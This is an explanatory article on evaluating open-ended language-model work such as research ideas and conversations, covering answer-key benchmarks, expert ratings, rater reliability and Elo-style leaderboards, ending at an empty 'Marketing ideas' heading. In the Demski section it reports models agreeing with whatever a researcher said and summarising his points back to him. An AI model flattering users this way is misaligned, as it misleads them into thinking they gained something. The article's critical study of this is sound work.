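# How to evaluate ideas and open-ended conversations from language models when there is no right answer

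## What answer-key benchmarks can and cannot score

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to write software, look things up, draft documents and think problems through. Developers and researchers evaluate how well the models do this work, and most evaluations compare a model's output with a right answer written beforehand.

Many requests are open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer. If someone wants ideas for a research project, or a conversation about whether to change jobs, many different replies could help, and nobody can list them all in advance. To evaluate a model's replies, researchers ask experts for ratings, have people or other models choose between two outputs, collect verdicts from users, or wait to see how an idea turns out. These methods tend to cost more than checking replies against an answer key, or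 to leave more room for dispute.

### From questions to a score

The ordinary method uses a benchmark, a fixed test that anyone can give to any model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the standard kind as a curated selection of questions and answers. The makers of the test collect the questions and store a right answer to each. The stored answers form the answer key; for programming tasks, automatic checks that run the model's code do the same job. A tester sends each question to the model, normally once, and records the output. A program compares the output with the key and gives a mark m of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The score is the average mark over all N questions:

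score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

Most benchmarks use exact matching to score answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching, and 40.7% used nothing else. Human ratings appeared in 13.0%, and only 1.8% relied on them alone. Exact matching is attractive because it is cheap, and anyone with the questions and the key can rerun the test and check the result.

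An average score can hide a model's inconsistency, even when every question has a clear answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. When a model had to get every repeat and every variant in a family right, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. A tester who takes one output per question doesn't see this drop. Part of it is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time.

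### What Humanity's Last Exam tracks

Answer-key benchmarks can track progress closely when questions have settled answers, as in Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised the exam because older tests had become too easy. Models had passed 90% on popular benchmarks, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the exam's paper. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions from specialists. About 24% are multiple-choice, and the rest need an answer that matches the key exactly. A second language model compares each answer with the key, with instructions only to check for a match.

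In early 2025 the best model on the full set, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 74.2% for the model of that name, launched in November 2026. Fable 5.2 had tools, which usually means web search or the ability to run code, while Phan and colleagues describe none in their set-up, so tools account for some unknown part of the rise. Luck in the choice of questions accounts for very little of the 66-point rise, because with 2,500 questions a score near 74% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

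Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement with the answer key at 15.4%. Disputed answers matter little when models score 8%, but once scores reach the eighties, some of the difference between two models may come from whose answers match the key's mistakes. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, replaced the exam in its overall index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. It also moved 60% of the index to tests with private questions or withheld answers. This addresses a separate problem, that a model trained on the questions may only be remembering the answers.

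This precision is possible because the organisers banned open-ended questions. In their instructions to reviewers, they gave a score of zero to a submission that began "Explain why". Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high score therefore does not demonstrate skill at open-ended research or creative problem-solving.

### A request with no key

Suppose a benchmark designer tries to add one such item anyway: "give me ideas for a role-playing game", meaning a game in which the players act as characters in a shared story. She needs a right answer to store, and settles on a game about mapmakers in a drowned city. A model that proposes smugglers who trade in memories now gets zero, as does nearly every other good reply. A longer key would help a little. It still could not contain the ideas that nobody has had yet, and those may be the ones the user wants most. (For scientific ideas, researchers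 can match a model's proposals to papers that appeared later, a partial substitute for a key.)

An evaluator without an answer key can ask someone to mark each idea out of ten, but the average mark doesn't measure variety. Ten ideas that earn eight marks each average eight, whether they are ten different games or one game about mapmakers repeated ten times with the city renamed. The tenth version is worth almost nothing to a user who has read the other nine. Gwern's essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* criticizes benchmarks in general for considering each output in isolation, which means they don't penalize a model for a lack of variety.

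The marks also depend on who is asking. A list of simple, familiar ideas would suit a complete beginner with a free evening but be useless to somebody with a half-written rulebook, who needs ideas that fit the existing rules. Gwern observes that most research on "preference learning", which trains models on people's choices, tries to predict what is popular rather than learn what each person likes.

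The scores also come too early, before what researchers call execution, when somebody carries out the proposed idea. A premise for a game can read well but turn out to be dull to play, which the user discovers only after writing the rules and finding players. Unlike an answer key for arithmetic, which is complete before the model starts work, the best evidence about a game arrives months after the model has finished.

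An answer-key benchmark gives zero to a reply that asks a clarifying question instead of offering ideas, even when the question would help the user more. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes his brother typing something like "I'm thinking about making an RPG" into Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Bing returned a reasonable list of things to consider when making a role-playing game. But his brother already had a specific game in mind and hadn't finished explaining it, so the generic advice was no use to him. Demski thinks it would have been better to ask, "What kind of RPG are you interested in making?" A user with no game in mind might have preferred the list, though, so you can't tell from the opening message alone which reply is best.

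### Servant and collaborator

From this episode, Demski distinguishes a servant, who takes a request and delivers, from a collaborator, who first finds out what the other person is trying to do and writes the report once the request is clear. He compares the chatbots of the time to a nervous intern in their first week, who runs off to write something up at the slightest prompt. He says companies build servants because finished work is easier to collect as training data than the back-and-forth that produced it, and because a button that returns a result is easier to imagine than a shared way of working and appeals to the people who control budgets. Benchmarks plausibly add to the pressure. Only a delivered answer can earn marks against a key, so a developer who trains toward such scores has little reason to teach a model to ask questions first.

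His essay also describes where the models of early 2024 did and did not help him. Their first attempt at code might be junk, but he could keep pointing out the problems until the program worked. When he discussed his own research, a kind of mathematical philosophy, the models agreed with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him. When they did attempt structured reasoning, it was usually wrong. This puzzled him, because both activities turn descriptions in ordinary language into something formal. He thought that his research's scarcer training data and greater difficulty might each explain part of the gap.

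Demski's account is dated and limited evidence about models. He says that he ran no systematic experiments and that most of his experience predated Claude 3, which seemed somewhat better to him. He also allows that he may be a weaker programmer than safety researcher, and so easier to impress with code. Models have since gone far beyond what he described. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In his contrast, however, that result belongs with code, because proof-checking software accepts or rejects each step. The difference in feedback that he described still matters. When code breaks, the user sees it fail and can paste the error back in, but a user who receives a fluent summary of his own argument gets no error message and may not notice that he has gained nothing.

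### Ideas and conversations are separate things to measure

Demski's two stories concern different quantities, the quality of ideas and the success of a conversation. A judge who never met the user can assess the ideas from the text alone, with the model's name removed. The success of a conversation depends on whether the particular person talking to the model got what they came for, even if that need became clear only several turns in (a turn is one message by one party).

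The quality of a model's ideas can differ from the usefulness of the conversation. Every item on Bing's list may have been sound, but the conversation still did not help Demski's brother. He might have left with a better game if the model had asked four good questions and proposed nothing. A user can also enjoy a conversation in which the model agrees with everything and no idea improves. A single "helpfulness" score would combine idea quality, usefulness and enjoyment, so a researcher who saw it rise could not tell which had changed.

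### Four terms from measurement

Without an answer key, a researcher has to measure a proxy, something that stands in for quality. For the game request, one proxy is the number of distinct ideas in a reply, and another is the user's star rating. Answer-key benchmarks use proxies too. GSM8K, an example Bean and colleagues use, treats exact answers to grade-school word problems as a proxy for multi-step mathematical reasoning. A proxy becomes unreliable when a model can raise it without improving what it stands for, for instance by splitting one idea for a game into three.

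Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it handles larger numbers. In their review, 53.4% of benchmarks came with evidence of validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adds that researchers mostly report a benchmark result as though it were the ability itself.

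Two sensible proxies for the quality of open-ended work can give different results. AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style knowledge work included in Anthropic's table, is scored both by the percentage of marks earned on a rubric (a written list of criteria) and by an Elo score, which measures strength from head-to-head comparisons. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are almost level on the rubric, at 61.8% and 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 leads by 189 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about three comparisons in four. At least one of these scores misses something that the other picks up, and there is no answer key for deciding which to trust.

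Reliability is whether a repeated measurement gives the same score. A judge who gives the mapmakers eight out of ten on Monday and five on Friday, with nothing changed in between, is an unreliable instrument. Reliability does not guarantee validity: a word count comes out the same every time and reveals almost nothing about whether a game is any good. (Kelly and colleagues use the word differently, for the consistency of a model's answers. In measurement it describes the score.)

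Inter-rater agreement is how far independent raters give the same verdict on the same item. Raw agreement flatters the raters, since two people who toss coins over a yes-or-no question agree half the time. Researchers therefore often correct for chance. One common correction, the Brennan–Prediger kappa, is

κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where p is the share of items on which the raters agree and k is the number of possible verdicts. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for coin-tossing. Bean and colleagues had two reviewers read each of 46 papers in their own study, and got an average kappa of 0.524 across 30 questions. On a yes-or-no question that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. These were specialists filling in a form about published papers, a far more factual job than judging whether a game sounds fun.

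The meaning of low agreement between judges is disputed. Gwern cites "Direct Preference Optimization", a paper on a method for training models on people's choices, which found that people disagreed up to 35% of the time over simple summaries. If each verdict was a choice between two summaries, 35% disagreement means that agreement corrected for chance is only 0.30. By Gwern's account, the paper treats this disagreement as a reason to let language models stand in for human judges. Gwern takes it as a sign that there may be no single human preference to model. A researcher can test whether the disagreement is noise or taste by asking the same people again some weeks later. If each person repeats their own verdict and still differs from the others, the disagreement is taste, and averaging it away discards part of what the study set out to measure.

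## Expert ratings of single ideas

The most direct way to judge an idea that has no answer key is to ask experts in the field. The researcher hides where each idea came from and rewrites all the ideas in one style so that the wording doesn't reveal which ones came from a model. The experts then score each idea on separate scales, commonly novelty (how far it differs from existing work), feasibility (whether somebody could carry it out), excitement, and expected effectiveness. Finally, the researcher averages each idea's scores across experts.

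### The Consensual Assessment Technique

Psychologists developed much of this procedure before language models existed, to judge work such as poems and collages, which also have no right answer. In 1982 the social psychologist Teresa Amabile published the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT). Amabile and Pillemer (2012), in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, recount that she wanted to run experiments on how people's surroundings affect their creativity. The tests of the time measured lasting differences between individuals, which get in the way of such experiments, so she gave everybody the same open-ended task and had experts rate the results. In an early experiment, students made paper collages, and the judges generally rated the collages as less creative when the students had expected art experts to evaluate them.

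The CAT does not define creativity. It treats a product as creative to the extent that experts, rating independently, agree that it is. Everything then depends on how the experts reach their agreement. Amabile and Pillemer, and Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, give these conditions for valid use:

- The task leaves room for novel work, does not depend much on special skills that vary widely among the participants, and ends in something a judge can readily assess.
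- The judges have experience in the field.
- They work alone and follow their own sense of what is creative, without training, discussion or specific guidance.
- They rate the works relative to one another, and each judge sees them in a different random order.
- When a task is new, they also rate other qualities, such as technical execution, so that the researcher can check that the creativity marks measure something separate.
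- The reliability of their marks, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches at least 0.70.

Because the marks are relative, a 7 from one study can't be compared with a 7 from another. Sometimes the experts disagree too much for their marks to be useful. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five experts rated undergraduates' haiku, but even their averaged marks had a reliability below 0.20, so the researchers dropped the haiku from the analysis.

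Researchers often relax the rule against giving judges guidance. *Generative AI configurations across creative phases* reports an experiment on art and design students who used AI. Three judges rated anonymous work in random order, after practising on pilot examples with a written rubric. Such training may well raise agreement, but Cseh and Jeffries point out that it fits poorly with the CAT's reasoning, since judges who follow the same instructions may agree because of the instructions.

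### An experiment with 104 researchers

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, used expert ratings to compare a language model with human researchers. They recruited 104 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with language. Of these, 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them. The 24 who did both never reviewed their own idea. Most participants were PhD students or postdocs, and 72 of the 79 reviewers had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals.

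All the ideas were about prompting, or how to word a model's input to get better outputs. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as coding or factuality, and the AI system produced an idea on the same topic, so reviewers' preferences for certain topics could not explain a difference in marks. The writers and the system filled in the same template, which included a motivation, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content.

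In a small test of this disguise, expert judges correctly distinguished AI ideas from human ones 50% of the time, no better than guessing. However, the AI proposals were longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones, and a longer plan may look better thought out.

Two to four reviewers marked each idea from 1 to 10 on five scales and gave written reasons. Unlike CAT judges, they had a form that defined the points on each scale, and each of them saw only two to seven ideas. A review took 32 minutes on average. The reviewers marked 49 human ideas, 49 that the AI system had ranked highest, and 49 that Si had picked by hand from the system's output. Their average marks were:

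| Scale | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the system | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The system's lead of 0.80 in novelty is a little under half a standard deviation of the individual marks. Si and colleagues tested this lead in three ways. They first treated every review as independent, which overstates the evidence because several reviews concern the same idea. They then averaged the marks for each idea and compared 49 AI ideas with 49 human ideas. Finally, they compared the marks that each reviewer gave to AI and human ideas, which removes the effect of lenient and harsh reviewers. The lead in novelty was statistically significant in all three tests, but the lead in excitement was not significant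 in the second.

Human ideas scored 0.27 points higher on feasibility, but this difference could easily be chance. The standard errors that Si and colleagues report imply a 95% margin of about half a point either way, so the ratings are compatible with anything from a slight AI lead to a human lead of three quarters of a point.

### One idea against the best of thousands

The AI ideas were selected much more strictly than the human ones. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each topic, it looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short seed ideas, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of paired comparisons. Only the top-ranked ideas went to reviewers. Each human writer had ten days to submit one idea, for $300 and the chance of a $1,000 bonus. In a later survey, 37 of the 49 writers said they had come up with their idea on the spot. On average, the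 writers ranked their submitted idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas, close to the middle.

Selection of this kind can produce a large gap by itself. If the quality of a person's ideas follows a bell curve and the person can tell which idea is best, their pick from ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore read the result as a comparison of two processes for generating and selecting ideas in their survey of the field, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* They ask researchers to report how many ideas each side generated and how it chose among them.

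The comparison is fair from the point of view of someone using such a system, who sees only the top-ranked ideas. But the ratings do not show that the model's typical idea is more novel than a researcher's, or that its best ideas are better than a researcher's best. A high rating is also a prediction that an idea will turn out well when carried out. When Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out both human and model ideas, the human ideas did better on many measures.

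### How far reviewers agreed

Si and colleagues measured agreement by splitting each idea's reviewers at random into two halves. They took the ideas that one half had put in the top or bottom quarter and checked whether the other half placed them on the same side. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Correcting for chance with the kappa formula given earlier gives only 0.12.

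Peer reviewers of finished papers agree more. On the same measure, Si and colleagues report 66.0% agreement for a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. They calculated 71.9% for about 1,200 papers on language models submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024. Corrected for chance, these figures are 0.32 and 0.44.

Si and colleagues think the gap most likely arises because conference reviewers can see how the experiments turned out, whereas their own reviewers had only a plan. The number of reviewers may matter as well. Most ideas in their study had two or three, so half of an idea's reviewers was often one person, while conference papers usually get three or more reviews. Reviewers can also disagree when they have results to look at. In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), 50 people with graduate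 degrees and relevant expertise compared pairs of AI-written reports on experiments that had already been run. Participants agreed with each other on only 58% of judgments, although the study used just ten pairs of reports.

Low agreement does not overturn the novelty result. Random errors in single marks largely cancel out across 49 ideas, so a study can show that one group of ideas got higher marks even if it cannot reliably rank those within it. The same marks are much less useful for choosing one idea to work on.

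### How many raters are enough

Averaging over more raters makes a mark more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the gain. Suppose that marks vary for two reasons: the ideas differ in quality, with variance T, and each rater makes random errors, with variance E. The reliability of one rater's marks is the share of the variance that comes from quality:

r = T / (T + E)

Averaging over k raters leaves T as it is and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is then T / (T + E/k), which works out as

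kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.3, the average score from five raters has a reliability of 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68, and the average from ten has a reliability of about 0.81. The second five raters add much less than the first five.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, applied the formula to Si and colleagues' data, leaving out the ideas that Si had picked by hand. They split each idea's ratings into two halves, which correlated at 0.262 for novelty and 0.123 for feasibility. Adjusting for the full number of reviewers gives reliabilities of 0.415 for novelty and 0.219 for feasibility. The 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.11 to 0.61 for novelty and including zero for feasibility, but both estimates are far below the CAT's threshold of 0.70.

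Most of those halves contained only one score, so 0.262 is roughly the reliability of one reviewer. On that basis, a study would need about seven reviewers per idea to rate novelty with a reliability of 0.70, and about 17 to rate feasibility equally reliably. At the $25 that Si and colleagues paid per review, 17 reviews for each of 98 ideas would cost nearly $42,000.

Ratings from many novices can look better than ratings from a few experts, because averaging over more raters raises reliability. Cseh and Jeffries describe a study in which 106 college students and ten expert poets rated more than 200 poems. The students' ratings had a reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the poets'. When the researchers used only ten students, reliability fell to 0.53. By the Spearman-Brown formula, one poet has a reliability of about 0.33 and one student about 0.10, so it would take around 40 students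 to match the ten poets. Even then, the average would measure what students like in a poem, which may not be what poets value.

The formula also assumes that raters err independently. If every reviewer overrates ideas that use technical vocabulary, adding reviewers makes the average more repeatable but does not reduce that bias.

### Why experts disagree

Some disagreement between experts comes from carelessness. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), two authors judged whether research ideas were novel. At first they used three categories and often disagreed over where "moderately novel" ended. They then switched to two categories, novel and not novel, and judged each idea only against a fixed set of papers. Eight disagreements remained. In four of them, one expert had overlooked a detail in a paper. In two, the experts saw a subtle contribution differently,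 and the other two are unexplained.

Using a fixed set of papers also removes differences in reviewers' knowledge of earlier work, which most studies leave in place. In Si and colleagues' experiment, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to show that an idea was not new. A reviewer who knows such a paper will rate the idea low for novelty, while one who doesn't may rate it high, even if they would agree once both had read the paper.

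Raters may also judge by different criteria. *A CAT with Caveats* reports an experiment in which 16 professional graphic designers rated the creativity of 60 artworks. Some were told to discount technical execution, and they agreed with one another more than the others did. Presumably some designers without this instruction gave credit for skilful work and others did not. The CAT's rule against guidance is meant to protect the judges' own opinions, but here it made the ratings less reliable.

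Harsh and lenient raters can still largely agree on which items are better. In a study of film ratings that Cseh and Jeffries cite, critics gave much lower marks than novices, but the two groups' ratings correlated very highly. Harshness is mainly a problem when different raters see different ideas, as in Si and colleagues' experiment, because an idea can then get lower marks just because it was assigned a harsh rater.

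### Noise or taste

More or better-informed raters can reduce these errors but cannot remove differences in taste. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected data that help distinguish errors from taste. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 AI-generated ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. Gu and colleagues trained a separate model to predict each researcher's ratings. They then tested each model on pairs of ideas from 80 other requests and counted how often it picked the idea that the researcher had rated higher.

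The models were right 76.6% of the time for one researcher and 80.0% for the other. They could not have done this well if the ratings had been mostly noise. Gu and colleagues then swapped the models, so that each predicted the ratings of the researcher it had not learned from. Accuracy fell only to 74.7% and 74.6%. Most of what the models could predict was therefore common to both researchers, and personal taste added about two percentage points for one and five for the other. With only 80 requests, the smaller gap could be chance. Models trained on ratings by language models predicted the two researchers' ratings less accurately (46% to 67%), but those models also worked from different input.

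The two researchers' tastes may differ more than they appear to here, because the ideas they rated came from five language models of very different strength, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol. Many pairs probably had an obvious winner, and people who agree about those could still disagree about two good ideas. The models that predicted their preferences were wrong on a fifth to a quarter of the pairs, which could be due to inconsistent ratings or to personal taste that the models failed to learn. Having the same two people rate the ideas again would help to separate these explanations.

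Gu and colleagues also trained a small model to generate ideas suited to each researcher, and compared its ideas with those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One researcher preferred the tailored idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17. Someone choosing at random would pick the tailored idea 19 or more times about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that tailoring worked.

On this evidence, much of the disagreement about research ideas is probably noise, but two people are too few to be sure. Taste probably matters more for something like a role-playing game, where the aim is the players' enjoyment.

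### What an overall mark hides

Si and colleagues' reviewers gave each idea an overall score as well as the four separate ones. The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). An exciting idea could therefore get a high overall score almost regardless of whether anybody could carry it out. Such a score would be a poor guide for somebody who wants a game for four friends on a free evening if the top idea needs forty players and a year of preparation.

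Averaging the separate scales gives feasibility more weight, but it still gives an idea with 9 for novelty and 3 for feasibility the same score as one with 6 for both. This matters most if ideas rated more novel tend to be rated less feasible. Yu and colleagues found that tendency when they plotted the expert ratings from Si and colleagues' study, but it is slight. Si and colleagues put the correlation at −0.07, which is too small to distinguish from zero with about 300 reviews.

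Other studies don't settle the question for single ideas. *InnoEval* (2026), which describes an automated system for evaluating research ideas, also reports a slight negative correlation, apparently in the system's own scores. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) found a positive correlation of 0.23, but from only 30 ratings by six experts. The marks may understate a real trade-off, because a reviewer who likes an idea may raise all its marks a little, which pushes the correlations upward.

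The trade-off is much clearer between systems. Yu and colleagues ran several idea generators on the same language model, GPT-5.4, and had a panel of three other models score the ideas out of ten. Ideas from The AI Scientist, a system that automates whole research projects, averaged 7.90 for feasibility and 4.69 for originality. Those from Si and colleagues' generator averaged 4.37 for feasibility and 7.16 for originality. Averaging the two scores gives 6.3 for The AI Scientist and 5.8 for Si and colleagues' generator, a small gap that obscures how much the two sets of ideas differ. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping novelty and feasibility separate for this sort of reason.

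A system can also do well on both novelty and feasibility. Artiles and colleagues built a generator that looks for plausible combinations of concepts that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. Ten raters scored its ideas alongside those of Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a random baseline. The generator scored highest on novelty and feasibility, with 3.90 on each, though only ten of its ideas were rated, each by one person. It tied with Claude on overall quality at 4.03, so that score alone would give a user no basis for choosing between them, but Claude's ideas scored highest on coherence and promise.

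## Pairwise comparison and leaderboards

In a pairwise comparison, experts read two ideas and choose the better one. This is often easier than rating each idea separately. To give an idea 7 out of 10, a reviewer has to decide what a 7 means, and that standard differs between people and may drift over an afternoon. In a comparison, the other idea provides the standard. A harsh reviewer and a lenient one can both prefer a game about smugglers to one about mapmakers, and since each reviewer reads both ideas, the reviewer's harshness doesn't put either idea at a disadvantage.

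However, a vote carries less information than a mark because it doesn't record whether the idea won narrowly or easily. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, reaching 276 for 24 competitors. Researchers usually collect a few votes on each of many pairs, then combine them into one score per competitor. A simple count of wins would favour a model that met weak opponents, so they use a formula that adjusts for the opponents' strength.

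### The Bradley–Terry model and Elo scores

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that the chance of i beating j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A competitor with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 three times in four. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, which equals πᵢ/πⱼ, and these odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, the model predicts that A will beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even if A and C have never met.

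It is easier to work with differences than with ratios, so statisticians take logarithms. With θ = ln π, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A program then looks for the values of θ that make the recorded votes most probable. If y is 1 when i wins and 0 when it loses, the program maximises the sum of

y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

over all votes. A draw usually enters as y = 0.5. At the best fit, each competitor's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With only two competitors you can do this by hand: if A wins 75 votes out of 100, the odds are 3 to 1 and θ_A − θ_B is ln 3, or about 1.10.

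Leaderboards mostly print Elo scores instead of θ. Arpad Elo devised this scale for chess players, and on it a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

The two formulas agree if a difference of 1 in θ equals 400/ln 10 (about 173.7) Elo points. Leaderboards then add a constant, often 1,000, which doesn't change the predictions because they depend only on differences between ratings.

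For example, two scores on a leaderboard of research ideas, 1276.5 and 1099.5, differ by 177 points. Dividing 177 by 400 gives 0.4425, and 10 to that power is about 2.77. The odds are 2.77 to 1, so the higher-scoring idea should win about 73% of their head-to-head comparisons. By the same formula, a 50-point gap gives a 57% win rate, and a 100-point gap gives 64%.

Elo's method for chess updates the scores after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. That suits players who improve with practice. A released model normally stays the same, so it makes more sense to fit the scores to all the votes at once.

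The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number can describe each competitor's strength. No set of such numbers can reproduce a cycle in which voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a cycle could occur when one language model is inventive, another practical and the third clear.

### Research ideas in Ideation Arena

For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected over 6,000 votes from 105 active computer scientists, who compared research ideas in pairs. The ideas came from 24 competitors: 14 language models and ten research agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to draft and revise a proposal. Chen and colleagues built the agents from five designs, using both OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2 for each.

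Chen and colleagues gave every competitor the same literature to work from. They chose 2,191 published papers in the participants' fields and gathered the titles and abstracts of the works each paper cited. A system received one of these lists and had to propose a new method without searching for anything else, so it started from roughly the same position as the paper's authors. This made the comparison fairer between models but less favourable to the agents, because all five agent designs lost their search tools and the leaderboard ranks these cut-down versions.

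An expert in the topic then read two proposals in random order. The comparison was double-blind, so the proposals did not name the systems that produced them. The expert chose "A wins", "B wins", "tie" or "both bad" on each of five criteria: novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality. Significance meant the importance of the problem, and specificity meant the amount of concrete technical detail. For overall quality, the expert judged which idea they would be more willing to spend time and resources on.

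These are some of the resulting scores for overall quality:

| Rank | System | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1 | 1293.8 |
| 2 | AI-Researcher (agent) on DeepSeek V3.2 | 1276.5 |
| 3 | Claude 4.5 Opus | 1221.2 |
| 7 | DeepSeek V3.2 alone | 1099.5 |
| 15 | Virtual Scientists (agent) on DeepSeek V3.2 | 930.0 |
| 21 | GPT-4o alone | 829.9 |
| 24 | MOOSE-Chem (agent) on GPT-4o | 675.2 |

The 177-point gap in the worked example is how much higher DeepSeek V3.2 scored inside the AI-Researcher agent than alone. The agent used nearly seven times as much text. More processing did not generally raise scores, since the other four agent designs all scored lower than DeepSeek V3.2 alone.

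The five criteria produced almost the same ranking, with correlations above 0.95 between their scores. This is surprising because novelty and feasibility were almost unrelated in the expert ratings from Si and colleagues' study. However, those ratings were of single ideas, while these correlations are between scores for whole systems, and a weak system may write proposals that are worse in every way. The same expert also answered all five questions about a pair, so someone who had decided that one proposal was better may have favoured it on every criterion.

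### Noisy votes and a stable ranking

At least two experts judged 3,888 of the battles, as researchers call these contests. On overall quality, two experts gave the same verdict 56.8% of the time, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side. Chen and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as the kappa formula given earlier does:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

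Alpha has the same scale as kappa, but it can treat some disagreements as smaller than others. For example, a tie against a win can count as a smaller disagreement than a win against a loss. For overall quality, alpha was about 0.61, which seems much better than 56.8%.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. Only about 11% of verdicts on overall quality were ties. Experts voting at random in the same proportions would agree 41% of the time, or 50% if a tie counted as half a match with any verdict. Corrected for chance, 56.8% agreement gives a value between 0.14 and 0.27. Because there were so few ties, treating a tie against a win as a small disagreement could raise alpha to about 0.4 at most. Chen and colleagues probably calculated alpha differently. The raw figure is the safer guide to the reliability of a single vote, and it suggests that a second expert would often choose differently.

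Yet the ranking hardly changed when half the experts were left out. Chen and colleagues drew a random half of the experts 200 times and recalculated the leaderboard each time. The average Spearman correlation with the full leaderboard was 0.980, where 1 means that two rankings have the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated.

This is possible because each system took part in 434 to 643 battles. In 500 votes between evenly matched systems, chance moves the win rate by about 4.4 percentage points either way, or about 30 Elo points. With half as many votes, the margin grows to about 43 points. The whole leaderboard spans 619 points, so most systems stay at roughly the same rank. Systems with similar scores can still swap places, such as GPT-5.1 and AI-Researcher, which are only 17 points apart, with GPT-5.1 ahead, and have overlapping confidence intervals.

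A stable ranking can still reflect a bias that the voters share, such as a preference for longer proposals. When two systems were within 100 points of each other, experts preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time. After Chen and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, the new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.836 with the original, a far larger change than removing half the experts caused.

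It is unclear which ranking is better. Chen and colleagues read sample proposals and found that the weak ones often resembled abstracts, with general terms and no worked-out method, while the strong ones contained algorithms and experimental plans. A proposal with a real plan needs more words, so longer proposals may have an advantage partly because they are better.

### When both ideas are bad

Chen and colleagues counted both "tie" and "both bad" as draws. This is convenient because the Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for "both bad", but the two verdicts mean different things. An expert who calls two excellent proposals a tie has the same effect on the scores as one who rejects two useless proposals. Either verdict pulls the two systems' scores closer together if they differed beforehand.

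To see whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues added an imaginary competitor that represented acceptable quality and replaced each "both bad" vote with two losses to it, one for each proposal. The new ranking on overall quality had a correlation of 0.9991 with the old one. The change made little difference mainly because "both bad" votes were rare, occurring in about 0.4% of battles for the top six systems and 4.5% for the bottom six. The change could matter more with weaker systems or stricter experts.

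### Marketing ideas

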